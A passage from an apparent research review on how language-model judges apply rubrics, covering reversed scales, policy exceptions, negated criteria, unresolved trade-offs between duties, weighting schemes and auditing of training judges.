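Larger and newer judges can still respond to features of a rubric that carry no meaning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, took rubrics on which 5 meant excellent and 1 meant poor, and reversed the numbers so that 1 meant excellent. They left the criteria unchanged. To compare the results, they converted each score from the reversed scale back to the usual one:

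$$\tilde{s} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s$$

- $s$ is the score on the reversed scale.
- $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores available.
- $\tilde{s}$ is the converted score.

A judge that rates the tutor's hint excellent should give it 5 on the usual scale and 1 on the reversed scale. The formula converts that 1 back to 5, so the scores match. A judge that gives 4 on both scales has rated the hint good the first time and fairly poor the second, because a reversed 4 converts to 2.

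Some judges give different scores even when nothing changes, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the numbering is responsible. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran the usual rubric twice and calculated a deficit:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

Here $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of scores that match when the judge repeats the same evaluation, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share that match after the scale is reversed and converted back. The table shows five of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries.

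| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score after reversal | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Gemma-4-31B's scores almost never change between identical runs, so the reversed numbering accounts for most of its disagreement. GPT-5.4's scores vary more from one run to the next, and the reversed numbering adds little. This difference doesn't show up if one compares only the scores after reversal, where the two models look equally steady.

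Across seven judges and five benchmarks, 34 of 35 deficits were above zero, and 30 were larger than the 2 points that the researchers treat as negligible. Bigger models didn't reliably have smaller deficits. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

The measure counts any difference in score as a mismatch, so a shift from 4 to 5 weighs as much as a shift from 1 to 5. The mismatches also don't mean that the judges ignored the rubric, because most scores still matched after the reversal. Still, small shifts can change which answer wins. For two of the seven judges, reversing the scale changed which system ranked first on BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each task.

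Averaging the scores from the two directions reduces the dependence on numbering. It brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though often only slightly. On benchmarks where the judge picked the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases. Some of that gain may come from fewer ties, since an average can take more values than a single score. Averaging also doubles the number of judging calls.

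Some role rubrics, such as RoleFUZZER's, use higher numbers for worse behavior. RoleFUZZER's judge, GPT-5-mini, had deficits of 1 to 12 points when Kim and colleagues reversed scales of quality. It may have less trouble with RoleFUZZER's scale, where a higher number means a more serious violation, because that order is more natural than a reversed scale of quality. A developer could check by running the same conversations with the levels named in words.

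### Exceptions, conditions and unfamiliar terms

Professional rules often depend on one another. For instance, a financial adviser may have to keep a client's affairs confidential except when the law requires disclosure. A judge that applies each sentence of such a standard in isolation will reach wrong verdicts even though it has paid attention to the text.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges follow the rubric they are given, using 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot on topics including academic integrity, privacy and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three written policies of increasing difficulty, and the judge must list every rule the chatbot violated.

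In one conversation, the founder of a start-up wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. At the first level, the judge can assess each rule separately. One rule forbids the chatbot from outlining how to collect sensitive voice data automatically without prompting users. The chatbot outlines the steps, so it violates the rule.

The second level adds rules that change the effect of others:

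- An *exception* can waive a rule. If the user says that the recordings will involve children and the chatbot acknowledges the risk, the ban on outlining the steps no longer applies. The chatbot must instead give the steps and describe a way to verify parental consent. It gives the steps and mentions experts on child data protection, but describes no way to verify consent. It has therefore violated the exception and no longer violates the original rule.
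- A *conditional rule* can make a rule stricter. The chatbot may normally provide code if it recommends a professional in the same turn, which it does. But if the user mentions a tight deadline, it must also say that the code is for educational purposes and warn of legal penalties for using it without resolving consent. The chatbot omits the warning, so it now violates a rule that it had satisfied at the first level.

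The third level rewrites the policy using terms from an invented regulatory framework. For example, a conversation enters "Contested Standing" when the user claims a legal exemption and the chatbot hasn't asked for proof. Because the framework doesn't exist, the judge can't rely on prior knowledge of privacy law and has to use the definitions in the text.

The best model overall was GPT-5.5, though Claude Opus 4.7 named the exact set of violated rules slightly more often at the first and third levels, with 58.1% and 13.7%. These are GPT-5.5's results:

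| Level | Average number of rules | Exact set of violated rules | Nearly the exact set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 84.8% |
| With exceptions and conditional rules | 29 | 35.3% | 74.6% |
| Invented framework | 33 | 12.9% | 44.5% |

The exact measure gives a judge that gets 28 of 29 rules right the same score as one that gets them all wrong. The last column uses a looser measure. In a case with six violated rules, it allows the judge to miss one and wrongly add another.

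Much of the fall in GPT-5.5's results between the first two levels may come from the longer list of rules. In a rough calculation, if a judge got 96% of individual rules right and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 rules right 52% of the time and all 29 right 31% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's results. Length alone does not explain the third level, where the same accuracy over 33 rules would give 26%, twice what GPT-5.5 achieved.

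Errors in the answer key can also lower scores a lot on this measure. Language models produced the labels by majority vote. Experts reviewed only a sample of the labels and agreed with more than 90% of them, and the researchers removed the cases that the experts disputed. If even 1% of the remaining labels were wrong, a perfect judge would match the whole key in only about 72% of cases with 33 rules. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well people would do.

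With separate rules, GPT-5.5 often matched words instead of checking what the rule required. One rule prohibited the chatbot from suggesting that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it had written. The chatbot said that "some might argue it deserves credit", then explained that most academic guidelines don't allow it. GPT-5.5 counted this as a violation, as if the chatbot had endorsed the view it was rejecting. Errors of this kind made up 54% of the sampled mistakes on rules where the conversation clearly showed whether the chatbot had complied.

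GPT-5.5 also ignored qualifying words. One rule banned giving "exact" deadlines for deleting biometric data. The chatbot had said to delete the data "after the event, perhaps", and GPT-5.5 found a violation even though this advice was vague. A judge that read the tutor's rubric this way might fail a reply for mentioning the final answer, even if the tutor had only said that it wouldn't give the answer.

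Once the policy included exceptions, they became the main source of errors for most models. The typical mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase matched, without checking its other conditions. GPT-5.5 wrongly listed a conditional rule as violated in only 2% of cases at the second level, but in 26% of cases in the invented framework, although the rules followed the same template. It treated these rules as separate obligations, when they only changed the conditions under which another rule applied.

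### One rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues also had some models, including OpenAI's policy-reading classifier gpt-oss-safeguard, judge one rule at a time, together with any other rules that affected it. They then put the verdicts into a list.

| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditional rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
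| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The smaller model almost never produced the right list when it had to work out how the rules affected each other. When the connections were stated, its performance came fairly close to GPT-5.5's. So a developer who writes exceptions into a role's standard would benefit from attaching each one to the criterion it modifies, especially if the judge is a small model.

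GPT-5.5 improved at the second level but did slightly worse at the first, where there were no connections to lay out. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges on single criteria for following instructions, found more generally that judging criteria separately helps. A separate call also avoids the *rubric interference* that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* found when a judge assesses several criteria together. None of this helped much with the invented framework, where the difficulty was understanding the terms.

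### Saying the same thing as a negative

The wording of a single criterion can cause misreadings even without any dependence on other rules. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for emotional support conversations, each in four forms and in both Korean and English. One criterion requires the counsellor to summarise the conversation at the end:

| Form | Criterion |
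|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. |
| Negated | The counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising. |
| Conditional | If the client has not said that no summary is needed, the counsellor summarises in the final turn. |
| Exception | The counsellor summarises in the final turn. This does not apply if the client has said that no summary is needed. |

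The affirmative and negated forms mean the same thing, and so do the conditional and exception forms. If a judge gives different verdicts to two forms with the same meaning, at least one verdict must be wrong, so the researchers could detect errors without human labels.

Six low-cost models judged 60 real support dialogues, which Claude had translated into Korean, and 144 short constructed cases. A model changed its verdict between two equivalent forms in 11% to 15% of cases. Each change involves at least one mistake, so the models were wrong on at least 5% to 8% of these verdicts. The true figure could be much higher, because a judge can also be wrong on both forms. Some verdicts would have changed even if the form had stayed the same, because a few of the models weren't fully consistent when given the same request again.

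The models also agreed less with each other when the criteria weren't affirmative. The table gives the average Cohen's kappa between models from different companies on the constructed cases.

| Form | Korean rubric | English rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Conditional | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Exception | 0.60 | 0.73 |

In one case, the counsellor summarised the conversation in the last turn. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the affirmative criterion as met in both English and Korean, and the negated criterion as met in English. It marked the negated criterion in Korean as "violated", explaining that the counsellor had summarised in the final turn. This was true, but it should have led to the opposite verdict. The model had described the conversation correctly but inverted the rule, so someone checking only the explanation against the dialogue would have found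 nothing wrong.

These negated criteria all have the form "does not do one thing without doing another", which is harder to follow than a plain prohibition such as "does not give the final answer". The risk may therefore be smaller for simpler negatives than the drop in agreement suggests. Claude also drafted all the rubrics and constructed cases, and no person checked them before the experiment. When Han and Kim left out the two Claude judges, the gap between Korean and English grew, so familiarity with Claude's wording doesn't seem to explain the gap.

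Agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.64 in Korean and from 0.71 to 0.78 in English when the judges had to write a reason before the verdict. Giving the judges one example that met the criterion and one that violated it raised agreement on the negated criteria in both languages. Neither change removed the gap between the languages.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better than the six main judges. It changed its verdict between the affirmative and negated forms in 3.5% of the constructed cases with Korean rubrics and in none with English ones. Opus could reason before answering, while the main judges had little or no opportunity to do so, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from a better model or from the extra reasoning. Opus also failed to complete about a tenth of its verdicts, mostly because it reached the length limit, and those cases may have been harder.

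Some disagreements were about whether a hint was enough to trigger an exception, rather than about grammar. In 36 cases, the client only hinted that an exception applied, for example by implying that no summary was needed. One model followed the literal wording about 90% of the time, while two others did so about half the time. A tutoring company whose rubric allowed full solutions when a student "asks to check finished work" would need to say whether that includes a student who only implies that the work is finished.

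### When almost any judge will do

The results in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) look surprisingly good by comparison. Lin had language models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and grade the answers. The six main judges were two low-cost models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort.

Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained only 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised the marks GPT-5.6 Luna's answers earned by up to 14% of the maximum, but changed the marks a judge gave by at most 0.6%. More expensive models gave nearly the same scores as cheaper ones. In two simple checks, the judges always gave an empty answer sheet zero and gave the official answers 99% on average.

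GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of Han and Kim's judges. On their constructed cases with Korean rubrics, it gave different verdicts for 14.6% of the pairs of criteria that had the same meaning. So the same model can look dependable in one study and erratic in another. Language doesn't obviously explain the difference, because Lin's judges also worked in a language other than English, Traditional Chinese. Part of the explanation may be that Luna ran without reasoning in the Korean study. Lin's task was also much easier in one respect, since most of the exam questions came with an official answer.

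Lin tested how much that answer mattered by removing parts of the rubric for 12 questions. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the judges are interchangeable and 0 if the score depends on who graded the response instead of its content.

| What the judge received | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and level descriptions | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
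| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability sharply and raised scores by about 7% of the maximum. The judges could still separate good from bad answers to a mathematics question and a civics question, probably because they could work out the right answers themselves. On the questions they could check only against the official answer, the score gaps between answers shrank to about a third.

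The paper's title therefore needs some qualification. Lin uses "rubric" for the whole scoring standard, including the official answer, which accounted for nearly all of the effect. A rubric for a role usually contains only the rest of such a standard, which made no difference here.

Essays are more like a tutor's replies because they have no official answer. The judges' scores for the six models' essays differed by at most 4% of the maximum mark, even with a rubric that described 26 levels. No human marker graded the essays, so we don't know whether they were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. Human marks would also be needed to show that the judges scored the other questions correctly.

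### Features that make a standard easier to apply

Having something definite to compare a reply with seems to matter a lot. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reversed the scales. For six of the seven judges, scores for whether a summary was consistent with its source text changed least, while scores for its coherence or relevance changed most. Safety was an exception, as it was among the most affected qualities on BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria were fairly explicit. Kim and colleagues offer their explanation of the pattern only as a hypothesis.

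A judge may also ignore a reference answer that contradicts what it already believes. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with different ones and told judges to grade against them. Judges often graded by their own knowledge when the new answer contradicted it, but they were almost as accurate as with the original answer when the replacement matched what they believed. They could clearly follow the procedure, so their failures came from the conflict. Lin's official answers were real, so the judges there would seldom have faced this conflict.

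For a role, the rubric would conflict with the judge's learned preference about good answers, which these experiments didn't test directly. But if a judge has a strong preference for replies that solve the problem, the tutor's rubric creates a conflict similar to the one created by a reference answer that looks wrong.

Judges also did worse when they had to find the relevant statement among 200, or work out which of 29 rules modified the others. They were less consistent on criteria with negatives, conditions and exceptions. A stronger judge can make up for some of this. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort hardly changed its results on separate rules, but improved its average matching score on the invented framework by 14.5 points. Spending more on the judge therefore makes more sense for a complicated standard than for marking against an answer key.

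These findings can help a developer turn the tutor's principles into criteria. "Leaves the final step to the student" requires the judge to decide what counts as a step. "Does not state that $x = 5$" is easier to check, but it is phrased negatively. "States that $x = 5$", with a negative weight, is affirmative and easy to check, and a good reply avoids the penalty by not meeting it. That criterion would catch the worked solution but miss a tutor who leads the student to $x = 15/3$ and stops there, which would be at least a partial violation under RoleFUZZER's specification. To catch that, the rubric still needs a criterion about how much thinking the reply leaves to the student, and there is no answer key for that criterion.

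## What does the judge do when the standard leaves a conflict open?

A judge can read every criterion correctly and still be unable to choose a winner from the rubric. Suppose a regulator asks an AI financial adviser for a client's transaction records, and the client hasn't agreed to release them. Answer A refuses to share the records without the client's permission, while Answer B hands them over. A does better on confidentiality and B does better on compliance, so a rubric that only lists the two duties doesn't determine which answer should win.

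Professional standards often list duties without ranking them. The adviser specification by Ghate and colleagues has four unranked principles. Under it, using fiduciary duty as an excuse to violate other obligations is a clear breach, but that doesn't resolve a conflict between confidentiality and compliance. CFP Board's *Code of Ethics and Standards of Conduct*, which covers certified financial planners in the US, lists complying with the law and protecting confidentiality as separate duties. In *Highlighted Revisions to the Code of Ethics*, the US National Association of Social Workers states directly that its code doesn't specify which values should outweigh others when they conflict, and that social workers can reasonably disagree.

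Such conflicts are fairly common in training data too. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of answers from two safety datasets, applying 21 principles one at a time. In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. Whoever labels such a pair has to give one principle priority, and the label doesn't record which.

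### Testing whether a rubric supports a winner

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call *silent value completion*, in which a judge picks a winner even though the rubric doesn't settle the choice, and doesn't state the extra premise that the choice requires. The term describes the verdict, not the judge's internal reasoning.

Their test tries every weighting that the standard allows. If all of them favour the same answer, the standard supports that answer. It is enough to calculate the two extremes:

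$$u_{\min} = \min_{w \in W} w \cdot x, \qquad u_{\max} = \max_{w \in W} w \cdot x$$

- $x$ lists the differences between the answers, one for each criterion. A positive number means that A is better, a negative number that B is better, and 0 that they are equal.
- $w$ lists the weights of the criteria, which are never negative and add up to 1.
- $W$ is the set of weightings that the standard allows.
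- $w \cdot x$ multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the results.

A wins if $u_{\min}$ is above 0, and B wins if $u_{\max}$ is below 0. Otherwise the standard supports neither.

For the two adviser answers, $x = (+1, -1)$, with confidentiality first. Suppose the weight on confidentiality may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, with the rest on compliance. At 0.3, the difference is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so B is ahead. At 0.7, it is $+0.4$, so A is ahead. The firm can settle the matter by adding a premise that narrows the range:

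| Allowed weight on confidentiality | Range of $w \cdot x$ | Supported winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.4 | None |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 | A |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.4 to −0.2 | B |

Assuming only that confidentiality is at least as important as compliance still allows a tie, because the weights could be equal. A wins if confidentiality's weight is assumed to be at least 0.6, and B wins if it is assumed to be at most 0.4. Both assumptions are compatible with the original list of duties.

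If a rubric gives no weights, the safest rule is *Pareto dominance*, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. By this rule, the tutor's hint doesn't beat the worked solution, because only the worked solution names the student's error. If naming the error outweighed the two criteria that favour the hint, the worked solution would win. The tutoring company's preference for the hint therefore depends on its weights, which rule this out.

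### Picking a winner without support

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test judges on such conflicts. It uses simple tasks, such as comparing numbers and converting units. Each answer passes or fails five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. Software can check all five, so the right scores are known. In one pair, both answers say that 66 is larger than 11, but one exceeds the word limit and the other omits a required fact.

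In the main experiment, the judges saw only a list such as "same, A only, same, B only, same", showing which answer was better on each criterion, rather than the answers themselves. The instructions required them to apply Pareto dominance and leave conflicts undecided, and banned weights, priorities and majority voting.

Six open-weight models, running without reasoning, correctly answered all 2,855 control cases, in which one answer dominated the other or the two were equal. But every model sometimes picked a winner on the 1,345 conflicts. The last column shows how often a model picked the same answer after the researchers swapped the labels A and B.

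| Judge | Picked a winner | Picked the same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0.0% |

Much of the problem was therefore sensitivity to the labels. GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer was labelled A in both orders for 766 of the conflicts, so those verdicts reflect no stable priority among the criteria. The six models made 577 stable choices, all for the answer that won on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned deciding by majority.

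In a rubric for a role, majority voting would make the result depend on how the author divides up the duties. If the adviser's rubric had three criteria for confidentiality and one for compliance, refusing the regulator could win 3–1. Merging the three confidentiality criteria into one would make it a 1–1 tie, even though the firm's view of the duties hadn't changed.

These failures occurred despite an explicit instruction to leave conflicts undecided. Many judging prompts contain only the question of which response is better. When Pan and colleagues asked that question and included the full text of the answers, the same six models picked a winner in 97% to 100% of a subset of 849 conflicts, even though they could have declared a tie.

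### What reasoning improves

Reasoning almost eliminated the errors on abstract lists. Pan and colleagues enabled reasoning in three models and tested them on every possible combination of five criteria, in several formats. The models wrongly picked a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, and they got every control case right. In one error, the model overlooked an entry, and in the other, it recognised the conflict but still chose the majority winner.

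GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, also correctly applied the Pareto rule when it had to read the answers themselves. It left all 400 conflicts undecided across 200 TradeoffBench pairs, each shown in both orders.

When the instructions no longer specified how to handle conflicts, the judge picked a winner in 176 of the 400 conflicts, although it could still leave a case undecided. It didn't state the premise behind its choice in 119 of these (29.8% of all conflicts), stated it in 52, and used ambiguous wording in the other five. The output format also changed between the two tests, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

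Its choices again depended on how many criteria favoured each answer:

| Criteria favouring each answer | Conflicts shown | Picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

In this table, GPT-6.1-sol usually left one-against-one conflicts like the adviser's open. It may not do the same for the adviser, because the TradeoffBench criteria carry little moral weight and the model may have had no reason to prefer brevity to completeness. A smaller test used responses from MultiPref, a dataset in which people compared answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When the model found a conflict between these qualities and had no rule for resolving it, it picked a winner in 36 of 37 cases. It stated a premise in 29 of them, such as a priority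 for one of the qualities. Stating a premise is much better for anyone reviewing the verdict, though the premise didn't necessarily produce the choice.

An explicit rule also can't help if the judge's own scores don't show the conflict. In 23 of the MultiPref pairs, four human raters had all found the same conflict. With the Pareto rule in its instructions, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgments on these pairs. In every verdict, the model applied the rule correctly to its own scores for the criteria, but those scores differed from the human ones.

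### Why reasoning can't supply a missing ranking

Two advisory firms could adopt the same list of duties but resolve conflicts between those duties differently. One would protect a client's records unless a court ordered their release, while the other would cooperate with any regulator. A judge that reasons only from the text of their shared rubric must give both firms the same verdict, and at least one firm will disagree with it. More careful reasoning can't change this, because the difference between the firms isn't in the text.

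A judge can bring in other knowledge, such as what the law requires or what most advisers would do. This may well lead to a sensible verdict, but it adds a premise the firm hasn't approved, and the firm can't correct a premise it doesn't know about.

The standard leaves conflicts open for human raters too. In seven of the 23 conflict pairs, the four raters disagreed about which answer was better overall, even though they all agreed which was better on each criterion. In four pairs, this happened even among raters who had also agreed on how much better it was. No such split occurred in the 50 pairs without a conflict. The numbers are small, but they show that raters can agree on every criterion and still disagree on the winner.

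Capable models don't all fill the gap in the same way, which makes the problem matter more in practice. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification for its models. Any two agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42.

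In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the refusal acceptable because the specification allows an assistant to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet found a violation because the specification also allows users to have their own material transformed. Each judge relied on a real provision and prioritized it over the other one.

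The scenarios were designed to force trade-offs, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher. Some disagreements were about what a provision meant, and clearer wording could resolve those without ranking the provisions.

### Declaring weights

The most direct remedy is for the firm to add the missing weights to the standard, since a weighted sum requires them. The firm can give ranges instead of exact numbers, because the interval test works with both.

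Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four qualities and chose an overall winner. Pareto dominance alone decided 78.0% of the comparisons. Limiting each quality's weight to between 0.2 and 0.4 raised this to 80.5%. The extra verdicts came from comparisons where three qualities favored one model and the fourth favored the other, because the three must weigh at least 0.6 together and the fourth at most 0.4.

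But the added verdicts were less reliable. They contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts based on dominance. A firm can reduce this risk for a duty it wants to protect by allowing that duty more weight. When Pan and colleagues allowed the quality covering trust, ethics and safety a weight of up to 0.55, the 238 conflicts in which it alone opposed the other three became undecided again.

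If the people setting the standard can't name a range, a developer can infer one from their choices. Pan and colleagues used up to four past choices from each of 80 MultiPref raters to work out which weightings fitted that person. This settled 110 more cases. The rater had a preference in 106 of them, and the new verdict contradicted it in 16 (15%), perhaps because four examples are too few.

A panel of professionals could check the weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as a claim about relative importance and tests whether they rank criteria as experts do. It also measures how much of its score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. With weights of 0.6 on confidentiality and 0.4 on compliance, an answer that breaks the compliance rules keeps 60% of its score. Adding easier criteria to the rubric would raise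 that share, which is the compensation problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes.

Good weights also can't make up for the wrong criterion scores. When Pan and colleagues applied Pareto dominance to each MultiPref rater's own scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of cases. Using the average scores of three other raters raised this to 28.8% on the same cases. A firm therefore has to decide both how much each duty counts and whose reading of the duties the judge should reproduce, such as its compliance officers' or its clients'.

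### Ranking duties and writing exceptions

For some duties, no gain elsewhere should make up for a breach, however heavily that gain is weighted. Under a priority rule, compliance can always come first, with confidentiality mattering only between answers that comply equally well. B then wins without any numbers. But the rule is rigid, and would accept a serious breach of confidentiality for a tiny improvement in compliance.

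Calling both duties essential doesn't help the judge choose between adviser answers A and B. Each fails one duty, so under the gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* both score zero. The tie could be useful if a third answer satisfies both duties, perhaps by asking the regulator for its legal authority before releasing anything.

Professions often settle foreseeable conflicts with exceptions instead. CFP Board's *Client Confidentiality and Privacy* (2018) explains that the board's confidentiality duty specifies when disclosing a client's information isn't a violation. If one of these exceptions covered the regulator's request, B would no longer breach confidentiality. The differences would become $x = (0, -1)$, and B would win under every weighting that gives compliance any weight.

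An exception like this is more precise than a general ranking because it leaves confidentiality fully in force elsewhere. But whoever writes the exception has to foresee the conflict, and SafePyramid showed that judges also make mistakes when handling exceptions.

### Leaving the case undecided

When nobody has supplied a premise to settle the conflict, a judge can abstain. Pan and colleagues recommend that the judge score the criteria and ordinary software apply the interval test, so that the judge can't add a premise while combining the scores. The main drawback is that fewer comparisons get decided. In HUMAINE, Pareto dominance left 22% of comparisons without a winner, including some in which the answers were equal on every quality. A training method that needs a preferred answer couldn't use those pairs.

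Another remedy is to let the judge abstain when it is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure judge first searches the web and abstains only if that doesn't help. The paper uses human-labelled examples to set the uncertainty threshold so that, with high confidence, the judge's error rate on the cases it decides stays below a chosen limit.

Searching suits questions with a correct answer that the judge might not know. A search could find the regulator's legal powers, but not a ranking that the firm has never made. A judge could also be quite sure of a verdict that rests on majority voting, so an uncertainty threshold wouldn't flag it.

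### Referring the case to a person

A person with authority over the standard can supply the missing premise, but their time costs money. In its experiments on content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an uncaught error. If reviewers always find the error, a review is then worthwhile only when the model has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. An adviser's mistake could be far more expensive than a moderator's. If it cost 20 times as much as a review, referral would be worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above 5%.

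Sending only unresolved conflicts to people can make good use of their time. In HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues started with a rule that decided most cases by simple majority, then picked out the verdicts that the 0.2-to-0.4 weight range didn't support. These were 8.3% of the verdicts but included 54% of those that contradicted people's overall choices. Sorting cases by dominance and then by the size of the majority selected them equally well, so a firm wouldn't need a more elaborate method.

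The reviewer's decision may not be the only acceptable one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines items that have more than one correct rating. Common validation methods reduce the human ratings of each item to a single answer. In that study, the judge selected this way performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several answers. Reviewers of the adviser's case should therefore be able to record that both answers are acceptable.

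Human choices don't always follow the principles, either. In the two datasets that Buyl and colleagues studied, annotators rejected the answer that the principles favoured in 29% and 14% of the pairs where no principles conflicted. GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured, so some of these cases may be its mistakes.

### Can weights capture professional judgement?

Many professionals would object to weighting their duties at all. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that principles don't specify in advance how they should be traded off in borderline cases, so somebody has to interpret them in context. Buyl and colleagues make a similar comparison with courts, borrowing from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the idea that principles, unlike rules, have a "dimension of weight" and don't simply apply or fail to apply.

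The *Canadian Code of Ethics for Psychologists* ranks four principles by the weight each should generally receive in a conflict, but warns that the complexity of many conflicts "precludes a firm ordering". A judge would therefore misapply the code if it either ignored the ranking or treated it as absolute.

The objection to using one set of weights for every case is strong. Confirming that someone is a client and releasing ten years of records might both count as −1 on confidentiality, but few advisers would consider them equally serious. Graded scores can capture some of this difference, and separate weights for different situations can capture more. But Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their additive model can't express vetoes, strict priorities or duties whose importance depends on one another.

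Their data provide little evidence of how often this matters. With up to four choices per rater, no fixed weights could reproduce the choices of two of the 80 raters. With up to eight, this was true of four raters. That seems low, but the raters were comparing chatbot answers on three general qualities, and it is easy to find weights that fit a handful of choices. Professionals' decisions in difficult cases would be a much harder test of fixed weights.

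The objection is weaker against stating a premise for each case. A reviewer could write that compliance prevails here because the regulator has a court order and has asked only for the relevant transactions. This requires no general ranking, and the reviewer can still decide differently next time. But some experienced advisers may recognise the right answer without being able to explain it so neatly, and requiring a reason could push them towards whichever answer is easier to justify.

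## Does a written standard make role norms auditable?

Suppose parents complain that a company's AI tutor gives away answers, and the company hires an auditor to check whether the judge used in training was at fault. If the judge scores each criterion separately, the auditor can inspect five things. The last column continues the earlier example, in which the judge wrongly passed a full worked solution.

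| What the auditor can inspect | Question it answers | The tutor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What does the company want from a tutor? | The tutor should leave the final step to the student |
| Weights | How much does each duty count? | This criterion carries 4 of the 10 points |
| Verdict on each criterion | Did the judge find that the reply met it? | Pass |
| Written reasons | What did the judge cite in support? | The reply invites the student to check the answer |
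| Final score | What did training reward? | 0.8, the same as for the hint |

The auditor can trace the score back to one mistaken verdict, which a single overall rating would have hidden.

A scalar reward model provides only a score, so the auditor has to infer its standard by probing. They could score a hint and a worked solution for each of 100 problems. If the worked solution won 90 times, they would know that the model tends to favour worked solutions. They wouldn't know whether it was rewarding completeness, length or the presence of a final number, and would need more probes to separate these. The same probes work on a judge, but the auditor can also read in the company's rubric which reply should win.

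Whether a role's norms are auditable depends on three separate questions:

- **The text:** does it state a norm that the profession or the public would endorse?
- **The verdicts:** do they follow from the text?
- **The reasons:** do they show what produced the verdicts?

Whether a tutoring standard is good and whether a judge applies it correctly are separate questions. A judge can also reach the right verdict and give a reason that did not influence it.

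### Would the profession endorse the text?

Teachers can audit a tutor's rubric without knowing anything about machine learning, which is the clearest advantage of writing it down. They are likely to find more to correct if a model wrote it than if a person did. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics written by models and by people on 1,147 pairs of responses. They chose difficult pairs from existing datasets, including many in which the worse response was much longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators separately wrote yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and kept only the criteria that reflected a consensus.

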